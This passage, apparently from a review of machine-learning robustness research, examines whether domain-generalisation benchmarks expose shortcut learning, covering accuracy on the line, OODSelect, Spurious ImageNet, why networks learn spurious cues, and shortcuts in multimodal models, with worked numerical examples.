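In the earlier colour-and-shape example, where shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time in training, the line sloped downwards because colour was right for only 10% of images after the shift. Suppose the shift instead weakens colour only slightly, so that it is still right 80% of the time. For a classifier that follows colour on a fraction w of the images,

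$$\mathrm{standard} = 0.75 + 0.10w, \qquad \mathrm{shifted} = 0.75 + 0.05w$$

| Share of images on which the classifier follows colour | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 80% |

The points form a rising line just below the diagonal. Miller and colleagues found similar lines, but the shortcut alone produces this one. The classifier that ignores colour scores lowest on both tests.

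Suppose a mitigation method turns a classifier that follows colour on half the images into one that follows only shape. The classifier's accuracy rises from 42.5% to 75% on the planted test, where colour is right 10% of the time, but falls from 77.5% to 75% on the natural test, because colour is still a better guide than shape there. The planted test measured the reliance on colour correctly despite this mismatch, though anyone who cares only about accuracy on those natural images should still ignore the planted score.

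### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines a diversity shift as one in which test data come from a region of the input space that training did not cover, while the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, as the paper defines it, a spurious correlation in the training data changes or reverses at test. If a network has seen cows only in meadows and on beaches, photographs of cows in snow are a diversity shift. A test set with the same two settings but far more cows on beaches is a correlation shift. Only the correlation shift directly tests whether the network relied too much on grass.

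*OoD-Bench* (2021) estimates how much diversity shift and correlation shift a dataset contains, and finds that most existing datasets have mainly one kind. It also splits the shifts in ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 into these two components. Most training methods did better on datasets dominated by one kind of shift than on those dominated by the other, which may partly explain why rankings on Colored MNIST did not carry over to DomainBed's natural datasets.

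Later papers describe a similar division. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) says Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have simple shortcuts that change strongly, which suits methods that balance groups. It describes shifts like those in DomainBed as subtler and spread over many features. According to *Spawrious* (2023), the DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST contain no explicit correlation between environment and label.

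The same paper describes FMoW, the satellite-image dataset, as a natural dataset with a correlation that does not reverse between training and test. The mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), however, classifies FMoW as both a shift between sources and a change in the balance of groups.

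Whether a shortcut becomes harmful depends on the training data as well as the test set. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this with Colored MNIST. Adding a third training environment in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left the worst accuracy across environments far below the median. Adding a third environment with the relation reversed brought the two much closer. A test set that exposes a harmful shortcut in a network trained on images from one source may therefore expose none in a network trained on images from many.

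### The condition for exposing a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks cannot show whether a model relies on shortcuts, which is what researchers use them for. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not make the shortcuts in the training data harmful. On such a benchmark, a model that uses every correlation it can find still does well on the shifted data. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts.

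*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen et al., describes one such condition in words. The correlation between the shortcut and the label must reverse, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

An invented example shows how far is enough. Suppose a program extracts two numbers from each image, one from the object and one from the background. Each number averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the object number is right 84.1% of the time, and one that adds the two numbers is right 92.1% of the time. After the shift, the background number averages k for the first class and −k for the second, so the accuracy of the adding classifier becomes

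$$\mathrm{shifted} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+k}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

| Strength of the background cue after the shift (k) | Classifier using object and background | Classifier using only the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.8 | 89.8% | 84.1% |
| 0.4 | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| 0 (no information) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The background cue has to lose nearly 60% of its strength before ignoring it becomes the better choice. The noisy-shortcut regression discussed earlier had a similar threshold. A moderate change of camera or country could therefore weaken a shortcut considerably without making it harmful.

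This is also why we should not expect a rising line on a well-specified benchmark. Once k falls below about 0.41, the classifier with higher standard accuracy has lower shifted accuracy, so classifiers that differ mainly in how much they use the background cannot follow a tight rising line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, and conclude that a benchmark with accuracy on the line is probably misspecified.

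*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an audit of leading benchmark datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most still displayed accuracy on the line. The audit also lists the few datasets that met the conditions and draws lessons for making more, such as looking for natural interventions like a pandemic, which could plausibly change which patients a hospital scans and therefore the link between a feature of the scan and the diagnosis.

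The audit uses the line to judge whether a benchmark is misspecified, and that judgment can be wrong in either direction. Models that all rely on a harmful shortcut to about the same degree still form a rising line, so a benchmark could look misspecified only because the models were too similar.

The absence of accuracy on the line is even weaker evidence that a benchmark is well specified. The theory shows that a shift that exposes shortcuts breaks the line, but not that every broken line comes from a shortcut. Stanford HAI's account nevertheless describes benchmarks without accuracy on the line as well specified. On Camelyon17, near-duplicate patches may explain part of the scatter that Miller and colleagues saw. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* notes that quirks of slide staining may hurt accuracy at a new hospital, but this shortcut is plausible rather than demonstrated.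 Researchers who simply prefer benchmarks without a line, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend according to Stanford HAI, could end up with some that are merely noisy.

A more direct approach starts from a known shortcut and checks whether the shifted test exposes it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) does this for question answering by comparing scores on shifted datasets with failures already documented in particular models. For photographs, one could train a classifier on backgrounds alone and measure its accuracy on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2. If backgrounds still predicted some classes better than objects did, using them for those classes would be reasonable.

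### Searching inside a test set

A shortcut that helps on average can still fail on some images. In the colour example, colour is wrong for 20% of the shifted images. If shape is as reliable on those images as elsewhere, a classifier that follows colour half the time gets 37.5% of them right, compared with 75% for one that ignores colour. The line slopes downwards on these images, although it rises over the whole test set.

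Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such subsets in existing benchmarks. (Salaudeen is first author of both this paper and the audit.) Nobody has labelled the shortcuts in these benchmarks, so they built a search method, OODSelect, that uses only the record of which models got which images right. It works as follows:

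1. Train a large number of varied models on the usual training data and measure each one's standard accuracy.
2. Record, for every model and every shifted image, whether the model classified the image correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give every image a weight between 0 and 1 that indicates whether it belongs in the subset.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.

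If **s** is the list of weights, the search minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert \mathbf{s}\rVert_1\big)^2$$

The first term is the Pearson correlation across models, after the probit transform, between standard accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images. The second keeps the total weight close to S.

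They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, from AlexNet to vision transformers for the images, with and without pretraining. They ran the search on 60% of the models, chose its settings using another 20%, and computed the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. The table gives the correlation over all the shifted examples and the largest subset they tried that had a correlation of −0.3 or lower, their threshold for an inverse relation.

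| Dataset and shifted test | Models | Shifted examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, from a hospital absent from training | 1,800 | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (text), comments about other groups | 710 | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) |
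| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras), a new location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) |
| VLCS (five kinds of object), photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) |
| PACS (seven kinds of object), sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation is strongly positive on every full test set, but each set also contains a subset on which it is negative. On smaller subsets the negative correlation can be nearly perfect. It is about −0.99 for the chest X-rays at subset sizes of 10,000 and 30,000, and −0.96 for CivilComments at 25,000.

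The positive correlations for Camelyon17 may be compatible with Miller and colleagues' findings, because the two studies used different collections of models. A correlation tends to rise when the collection includes weak models, since these do badly at every hospital. The rank correlation at hospital 5 is only 0.48, which fits the scatter that Miller and colleagues saw among the more accurate networks.

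A subset can be much larger than the number of images on which the shortcut fails. In the colour example, if 200 of 1,000 shifted images have a misleading colour, a subset made of these 200 and 590 of the others contains 79% of the test set. Colour is right for 590 of its 790 images, or 74.7%, just below the 75% for shape. The more a classifier follows colour, the worse it does on this subset, so the correlation with standard accuracy is −1. Yet a classifier that always follows colour scores only 0.3 points lower on the subset than one that always follows shape, because the correlation reflects how consistently accuracy falls and not how far. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore compatible with a shortcut that misleads on a much smaller share of patients, and it does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose.

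### How much could the search produce by itself?

A search through 70,000 images for an unusual pattern will usually find something, so the controls are important. The correlations come from models that played no part in the search, which rules out the possibility that the weaker models were merely lucky on the selected images. The remaining checks at each dataset's largest inverse subset are less uniform.

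| Dataset | OODSelect | OODSelect, by rank | Random subset of the same size | Hardest examples, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
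| PACS | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Random subsets behave like the full test set, so a small sample doesn't explain the reversal. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, gives more mixed results. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions don't change when they use it, which is fair for chest X-rays, CivilComments, Terra Incognita and VLCS. But the rank correlation is positive at hospital 5 and on the PACS sketches, so a minority of unusual models probably causes the negative Pearson correlation there.

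As a control, Salaudeen and colleagues select the hardest examples, meaning those that the most models got wrong. They report that the correlation on these examples is near zero and rarely reverses, and conclude that their method, OODSelect, does not confuse shortcuts with general difficulty or label noise. The control is uninformative for small subsets. For up to 1,000 chest X-rays its correlation is exactly 0.00, as one would expect if every model got every image wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. With 7,500 X-rays it reaches −0.44, which is an inverse relation by their own threshold. OODSelect reaches −0.98 at that size, so difficulty explains at most part of the effect.

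Label errors are harder to exclude. Suppose 100 X-rays in a two-class task have the wrong label. A model that reads 90% of them correctly will score 10%, and one that reads 70% correctly will score 30%. More accurate models do worse on these images without relying on any shortcut, and the pattern will also appear in models held out of the search. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels of ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection, come from radiology reports and that nobody verified them image by image. Hospitals may also differ in what they count as a finding.

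One result counts against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had no training on the task, and accuracy on the selected subsets generally rose with standard accuracy. The weakest correlation on any dataset was 0.62. Mislabelled images should have lowered the scores of the better vision-language models too. But these models may be poor at reading X-rays and tissue slides, in which case their scores depend on other things, such as a bias towards one answer. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen all of the images in training or none of them.

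They also tried choosing the images that look least like the training data, as measured by CLIP. This often gave positive correlations and never the strong negative ones. Unfamiliarity apparently doesn't explain why better models fail on some images, which fits the distinction between diversity and correlation shift.

The most useful missing control is a search on held-out images from the training sources, which Salaudeen and colleagues do not report. If that search found large inverse subsets too, the shift could not be the cause. There is some reason to expect inverse subsets in ordinary test data, since Kaplun and colleagues found CIFAR images on which more accurate networks do worse.

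### What the selected images have in common

If a shortcut causes the reversal, the selected images should share some feature. In Terra Incognita, the researchers' examples of selected photographs show partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out look more like the training photographs, with centred animals in daylight. The researchers also used language and vision models to propose descriptions of the selected sets. One description proposed for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic", and the researchers acknowledge that the results were inconsistent.

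The chest X-rays allow a better check because they come with records about the patients. The models trained on four public collections and then predicted whether scans from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, showed any abnormal finding. Scans without a finding made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full set, so a change in class balance doesn't explain the reversal. The subset did differ significantly from the full set in sex, race, the label "Pleural Other" and the presence of support devices.

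"Pleural Other" rose from 61% to 68%. But if 38% of all scans have no finding, a 61% share of all scans would mean that almost every abnormal scan carries this leftover label, which is implausible. The percentages probably measure something narrower. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* cautions that an apparent gap between patient groups may reflect which conditions each group has, unless researchers compare the groups on the same mix of findings and labels. This caution applies to the differences in sex and race.

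The main chest X-ray result is also inexact, because the paper reports a correlation of −0.46 for the 55,000-image subset in its detailed results but −0.60 in a plot. The relation stayed inverse, though its strength changed, when the search and the check used models from different design families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The paper illustrates this cross-family comparison with the chest X-rays, where the effect is strongest.

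*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This reversal holds for average performance over that subset, not for each patient in it, and the subset may include many patients whom every model diagnoses correctly.

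OODSelect shows convincingly that a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can coexist with a consistent set of images on which better models do worse. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that a benchmark has no harmful shortcuts. OODSelect doesn't show that shortcuts cause the worse performance on these images, and nobody has identified the feature responsible in any of the seven test sets. The preprint's abstract says that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of mixing different kinds of examples. In the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues write that it "can be", which is closer to what the controls support.

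### If real shifts rarely make shortcuts harmful

The natural-shift benchmarks can reasonably be defended against the charge that they are misspecified. Researchers collected the test sets from the world, and accuracy on the line holds on most of them. If shortcuts usually still work after a change of hospital, camera or website, that is a fact about deployment rather than a flaw in the benchmarks. Anyone who only wants a classifier that works on next year's photographs could reasonably choose the one with the best standard accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that careful ordinary training matched the specialised methods on DomainBed, as we would expect if avoiding shortcuts brings little benefit there.

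In the OODSelect paper, Salaudeen and colleagues consider the argument that correlations which hold overall are not spurious. The argument has force if a spurious correlation is defined as one that fails to generalise. If colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and shape 75%, colour is a useful feature. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a correlation reflecting historical bias, such as one between occupation and gender, may hold in both the training and the test data and still harm the people it misdescribes. This changes the objection to the shortcut from poor generalisation to social harm. Bell and Wang list both among their four objections to shortcuts, and both are legitimate, but a natural test set scored by a plain average can test only for poor generalisation.

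The reply also depends on benchmarks being a fair sample of the shifts that classifiers meet, but they are not a statistical sample. ImageNetV2 was designed to repeat ImageNet's collection process, so a shortcut in ImageNet could easily have survived. In the OODSelect experiments, the shift in Terra Incognita is a single new camera location, and the chest X-ray shift is a single new hospital. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts, as measured by the NICO++ team. The evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that shortcuts rarely dominate under the mild and moderate shifts that researchers have found convenient to collect.

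Serious failures in new places need not come from shortcuts either. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the ResNet-50 that performed best on its own dataset, ChestX-ray14, had a specificity of 0.999 but a sensitivity of 0.001 on MIMIC-CXR, so it missed almost every case. The paper attributes many such failures to miscalibration, meaning that the threshold for calling a scan abnormal no longer suits the new hospital's images. If miscalibration is the whole problem, resetting the threshold using some local scans may help a great deal, and a method that does best on Waterbirds would address the wrong problem.

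The strongest case against relying on averages is a shortcut that is common everywhere. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the benchmark audit, described such a case to Stanford HAI, in which a network trained to detect a collapsed lung learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. If, hypothetically, 800 of 1,000 scans with a collapsed lung already showed a tube at both the original hospital and the new one, a natural-shift test could miss the network's reliance on the tube.

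| Network | Scans with a tube (800) | Scans without a tube (200) | Cases found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tube | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Ignores the tube | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The network that uses the tube finds more cases at both hospitals, so its overall detection rate is higher. But it misses 100 of the 200 untreated patients, for whom the network's answer matters, while the other network misses 40. Testing at another hospital won't reveal this if the scans there also include many treated patients. A hospital that plans to use such a network for diagnosis should measure its sensitivity on scans taken before treatment.

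## Do planted shortcuts resemble the ones that models learn from real data?

Natural-shift scores aren't enough to tell whether networks trained on real data learn the kind of shortcut planted in Waterbirds, because average accuracy can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Studies that identify particular shortcuts in trained networks provide better evidence.

### Shortcuts in ordinary scans and photographs

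The pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals picked up a shortcut that nobody had planted in its training data. Pooling scans from hospitals with different pneumonia rates is enough to create such a shortcut. In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 scans from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from one where 2% do. A program that recognises only the hospital gives every scan from the first the same high score and every scan from the second the same low score. Researchers often grade such scores by the AUC, the probability that a random scan with pneumonia scores higher than a random scan without it, counting ties as half. The program's AUC is 0.76 on the pooled scans but 0.5, which is chance, at either hospital alone.

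*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough search for shortcuts learned from photographs. A feature counts as harmful there if it makes a classifier name a class even when no object of that class is in the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues split an adversarially trained ResNet-50's score for each ImageNet class into components and generated an image that strongly activates each one. For ten components per class, a person looked at the generated image and the training photographs that activated the component most, and marked the component if they showed something other than the object. After a second person checked the marked components, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

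Neuhaus and colleagues then collected photographs that contain the feature but not the class object. Four ImageNet networks, three of them trained without adversarial images, classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also classified a bee on a feeder as a hummingbird, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Because the photographs were unedited, editing artifacts can't explain the errors.

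The team used these photographs to build a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 classes. A network's score is an AUC averaged over the classes. For the hummingbird class, the AUC measures how reliably the network assigns a higher hummingbird probability to a test image of a hummingbird than to a picture of a feeder alone. A network that ignores the feeder would score 1.

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
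|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | None | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21K | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | LAION, as in CLIP | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21K | 88.6% | 0.921 |

More accurate networks generally made fewer of these errors. Across the 12 networks with an ImageNet accuracy in the main comparison, the rank correlation between accuracy and score is 0.82, or 0.68 without the two adversarially trained ones. CLIP-style pretraining gave no advantage over ImageNet-21K here, although CLIP networks have higher effective robustness on the ImageNet variants. ImageNet-21K has separate classes for some of the misleading features, such as bird feeders and eucalyptus. Pretraining on it reduced the problem but did not remove it.

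Spurious ImageNet scores don't measure how often such errors occur in use, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that at least two of four chosen networks got wrong. Ordinary accuracy hardly reflects the problem either. Their repair, which needs no retraining, removes a harmful component's contribution whenever it raises the class score. For VOLO-D5, this raised the Spurious ImageNet score from 0.882 to 0.907 and left ImageNet accuracy at 87.1%.

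These shortcuts also differ from the Waterbirds one in how the cue correlates with the label. In Waterbirds, nearly all waterbirds appear over water, and water is also a strong sign of a waterbird. In ImageNet, a feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, and part of one in another 15%, but hummingbird feeders appear in no other class. A feeder is therefore strong evidence of the hummingbird label, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. Waterbirds mainly tests whether a network misses a bird when the usual background is gone, whereas a feeder causes a network to detect a bird that isn't there. Waterbirds can't expose this error because it has no pictures of a lake without a bird.

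### Why networks learn them

A medical scan may be ambiguous, so a network predicts better if it also uses the hospital the scan came from, just as it does by using colour in Colored MNIST. A photo of a hummingbird is enough to determine its label, and Nagarajan and colleagues studied this easier situation. The two skews they identified explain how a network can learn to rely on a shortcut it doesn't need.

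Suppose each training example has one number for the object, which always matches the label, and one for the background, which matches it 95% of the time. The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still put every example at least one unit on the correct side. On this data it ignores the background completely, however strong the correlation, so a strong correlation alone doesn't make this classifier use the shortcut.

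Real images add a complication, which is that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more of them. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A classifier that uses only the object must fit every image and so needs large weights. Alternatively, it can let the background sort the majority of images and use the object only for the few that the background gets wrong, which takes smaller weights overall. This is the geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority alone divided by the size needed to fit all the images, using only the object in both cases. If the background feature is +1 or −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

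$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the minority is so small that r is 0.04, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6. If the classifier gets an image right with a score of exactly 1, reversing the background then lowers the score by at least 1.2, so the classifier gets the image wrong. If the minority is nearly as hard to fit as the whole set and r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

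The statistical skew comes from training for a limited time. At the start, the loss is about the same on every image, so each image changes the weights by about the same amount. With a 95% correlation, 95 images in 100 increase the background weight and 5 decrease it, so the net increase is equal to that from 90 images. With no correlation, the changes cancel. Later the loss is small, so the corrections are small too. In data with no geometric skew, the reliance on the background fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from a thousand units of training time to a million only halves it.

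To separate the effect of imbalance from the geometric effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image in a set, one with the added feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new images to fit, so the geometry stays the same. Neural networks trained on the imbalanced set still relied more on the added feature, on digits and on CIFAR-10.

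Both skews can arise in real images as well as artificial ones, because they need only a feature that accompanies the label in most examples but not in a smaller group, which is common in real datasets. This is the best argument that planted data can reproduce the cause of a real failure. But the proofs assume that the object fully determines the label, that the background takes only two values, and that object and background are unrelated within a class. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other failures on real tasks and conclude that no single mechanism explains them all.

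### Ease of learning, noise and pretraining

Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, argue that Waterbirds and CelebA are too simple, because each has only two classes and one easily learned shortcut. They built SpuCoMNIST to vary properties that are fixed in those datasets. It groups the ten digits into five classes and gives 99.5% of the images in each class the same background colour. The coloured patch can be large, medium or small, which changes how easily a network learns it without changing the correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group balancing draws equally from every group during training. JTT (Just Train Twice) gives extra weight to the images that a first network got wrong, so it needs no group labels for training.

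| Coloured patch | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group balancing | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Medium | 66.0% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 65.0% |
| Small | 97.0% | 96.6% | 95.8% | 94.8% |

Ordinary training goes from complete failure to near-perfect accuracy as the size of the planted patch changes, even though the patch's correlation with the label stays at 99.5%. How strongly a real shortcut correlates with the label therefore does little to predict the damage it will do, which is also why Bell and colleagues based their measure K on what networks learn. The ranking of methods also changes with patch size. JTT is competitive when the patch is large and slightly worse than ordinary training when it is medium, with a spread of 18 points between runs. JTT finds the minority through the first network's mistakes, and when the shortcut is harder to learn, that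 network also makes mistakes on the majority.

Wrong labels cause similar trouble. With one label in 1,000 wrong, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the large patch fell from 74.8% to 56.9%, and group balancing's fell from 76.8% to 64.2%. A mislabelled image keeps the background colour of its old class, so it looks like a minority image of its new class. True minority images make up only 0.5% of each class, so if the errors are random, about one in six images in the minority groups has a wrong label, and both methods give those groups extra weight. Real datasets may well have a higher error rate.

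Waterbirds results also depend on pretraining. Researchers normally start from a network trained on ImageNet, which has already learned a lot about birds. Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiments with networks that started from random weights. The table shows rounded worst-group accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Pretrained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with augmentation | 75% | 10% |
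| JTT | 83% | 16% |
| Group DRO | 86% | 51% |
| Group balancing | 88% | 51% |
| DFR | 91% | 51% |

When networks were trained from scratch on Waterbirds, no method did better than chance on the worst group. The dataset has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn the difference between the two kinds of bird. A good score therefore shows that a method can make a network use bird features it already has. This ability is relevant to a company that fine-tunes a large pretrained network on ordinary photographs, but less so to a task such as reading scans, where the pretrained network may not have the features it needs.

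To get closer to real data, Joshi and colleagues made SpuCoAnimals from unedited ImageNet photographs. In its four classes, landbirds mostly appear against land, waterbirds against water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors, each by 20 to 1. They used CLIP to sort the photographs by background, so the group labels probably contain errors. The researchers still created the 20-to-1 ratio themselves by choosing which photographs to include.

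On SpuCoAnimals, ordinary training from scratch reached 84.6% accuracy on average and 9.5% on the worst group. The best method, group balancing with data augmentation, raised worst-group accuracy to 49.1% but lowered the average to 59.9%. JTT, which trains without group labels, reached only 11.8% on the worst group. These worst-group accuracies are far below those on Waterbirds with pretrained models, where the best methods exceed 90%, but the methods rank in a similar order. For the eight methods in both comparisons, the rank correlation is 0.86, or 0.76 if group balancing is scored with augmentation on SpuCoAnimals. This is some evidence that a ranking carries over from pasted birds to real photographs, though both datasets have the same kind of shortcut and their makers know the groups.

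For most real data, nobody knows all the shortcuts that models learn. Even a long list can miss some. One search of ImageNet reported 630 features in 357 classes but missed the hummingbird feeder, which Neuhaus and colleagues later found using a stricter criterion. People may not notice some shortcuts. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) filtered images of ten classes down to selected frequencies, meaning patterns at particular scales, and found that a ResNet-50 had strong frequency shortcuts for five of them, including airliners and zebras. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that two causal accounts can fit the same training data exactly but differ on which feature will stay reliable, so identifying a shortcut requires information from outside that data.

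### Several shortcuts at once

Real classes can also have more than one shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet's volleyball class, where both the background and other objects appear with the ball. The paper uses both planted and real shortcuts to test what happens when a method removes only one.

UrbanCars, the planted test, asks models to tell urban cars from country cars when both the background and a second object correlate with the label. It has 4,000 training images of each type, so the classes are balanced and only the shortcuts are skewed. The validation and test sets have 500 images each. The other test, ImageNet-W, alters ImageNet's evaluation images to test for reliance on watermarks, a shortcut that Li and colleagues discovered in nearly every modern vision model. The networks learned this shortcut from real photographs,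 and only the test images are artificial. Together with existing tests of texture and background, ImageNet-W measures how networks handle three shortcuts from the same natural training data.

In both tests, methods designed to counter shortcuts often reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on another. Large pretrained models also performed poorly, whatever their training data, design or type of supervision.

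An invented model shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier adds up three cues with the weights that minimise squared error. Each cue averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The car's shape gives the right class 84% of the time, and the background and the second object each do so 98% of the time. The best weights are 0.1 for the shape and 0.4 for each shortcut. If a mitigation method makes the background useless, the best weights become 0.17 for the shape and 0.67 for the second object. In the table, an unusual cue is one that points to the wrong class.

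| Test images | All three cues | Background cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual object | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Unusual background, usual object | 63% | 98.7% |
| Usual background, unusual object | 63% | 9% |
| Unusual background, unusual object | 1% | 9% |

A benchmark with only a background shortcut would show the method raising accuracy from 63% to 98.7%. But on photographs with an unusual second object, accuracy falls from 63% to 9%, because the background no longer compensates for the misleading object. Whether the method helps in practice depends on how often each kind of photograph occurs, which a single-shortcut dataset can't show.

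Reliance doesn't always shift in this way. *MiMu* (2025), which trains transformers to resist several shortcuts, reports cases where the result with a strong and a weak shortcut together fell between the results with each alone. Its explanation, that the weak shortcut dilutes reliance on the strong one, is a guess. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) found that its correction method worked slightly better on the background in UrbanCars than on the second object, which is small and harder to separate from the car. A method's success against backgrounds may therefore overstate how well it works against objects.

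The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that standard evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts and do not check whether it now uses meaningful features instead.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Much of this work concerns classifiers that researchers train for one task. People increasingly use multimodal language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words, without any task-specific training. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, looked for shortcuts in five of them using unedited photographs. Their procedure runs as follows:

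1. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. An object detector ranks photographs of the object by how clearly they show each of these things.
3. The model says whether the object is present in the 50 or 100 highest-ranked and the same number of lowest-ranked photographs.
4. The proposed thing with the largest difference in accuracy counts as the main shortcut for that object.

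They repeated this with photographs that do not contain the object, to see whether a shortcut makes models report it anyway. The table gives averages over the object types in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object present: recognised with cue / without | Object absent: reported with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% / 80.1% | 13.5% / 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 96.9% / 86.4% | 6.8% / 0.3% |
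| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 95.0% / 80.0% | 18.1% / 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% / 79.6% | 21.8% / 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% / 67.6% | 11.2% / 1.4% |

Both kinds of error appear in every model. A feeder was LLaVA's strongest cue for reporting a bird that wasn't there, much like the cue that causes errors in ImageNet classifiers. The gaps are somewhat inflated, because the procedure picks the largest of many differences for each object. Photographs without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller object. A comparison with a random baseline suggests that the gaps are not due to chance alone. The models are small or date from 2024, so the gaps may differ in size for the strongest current models.

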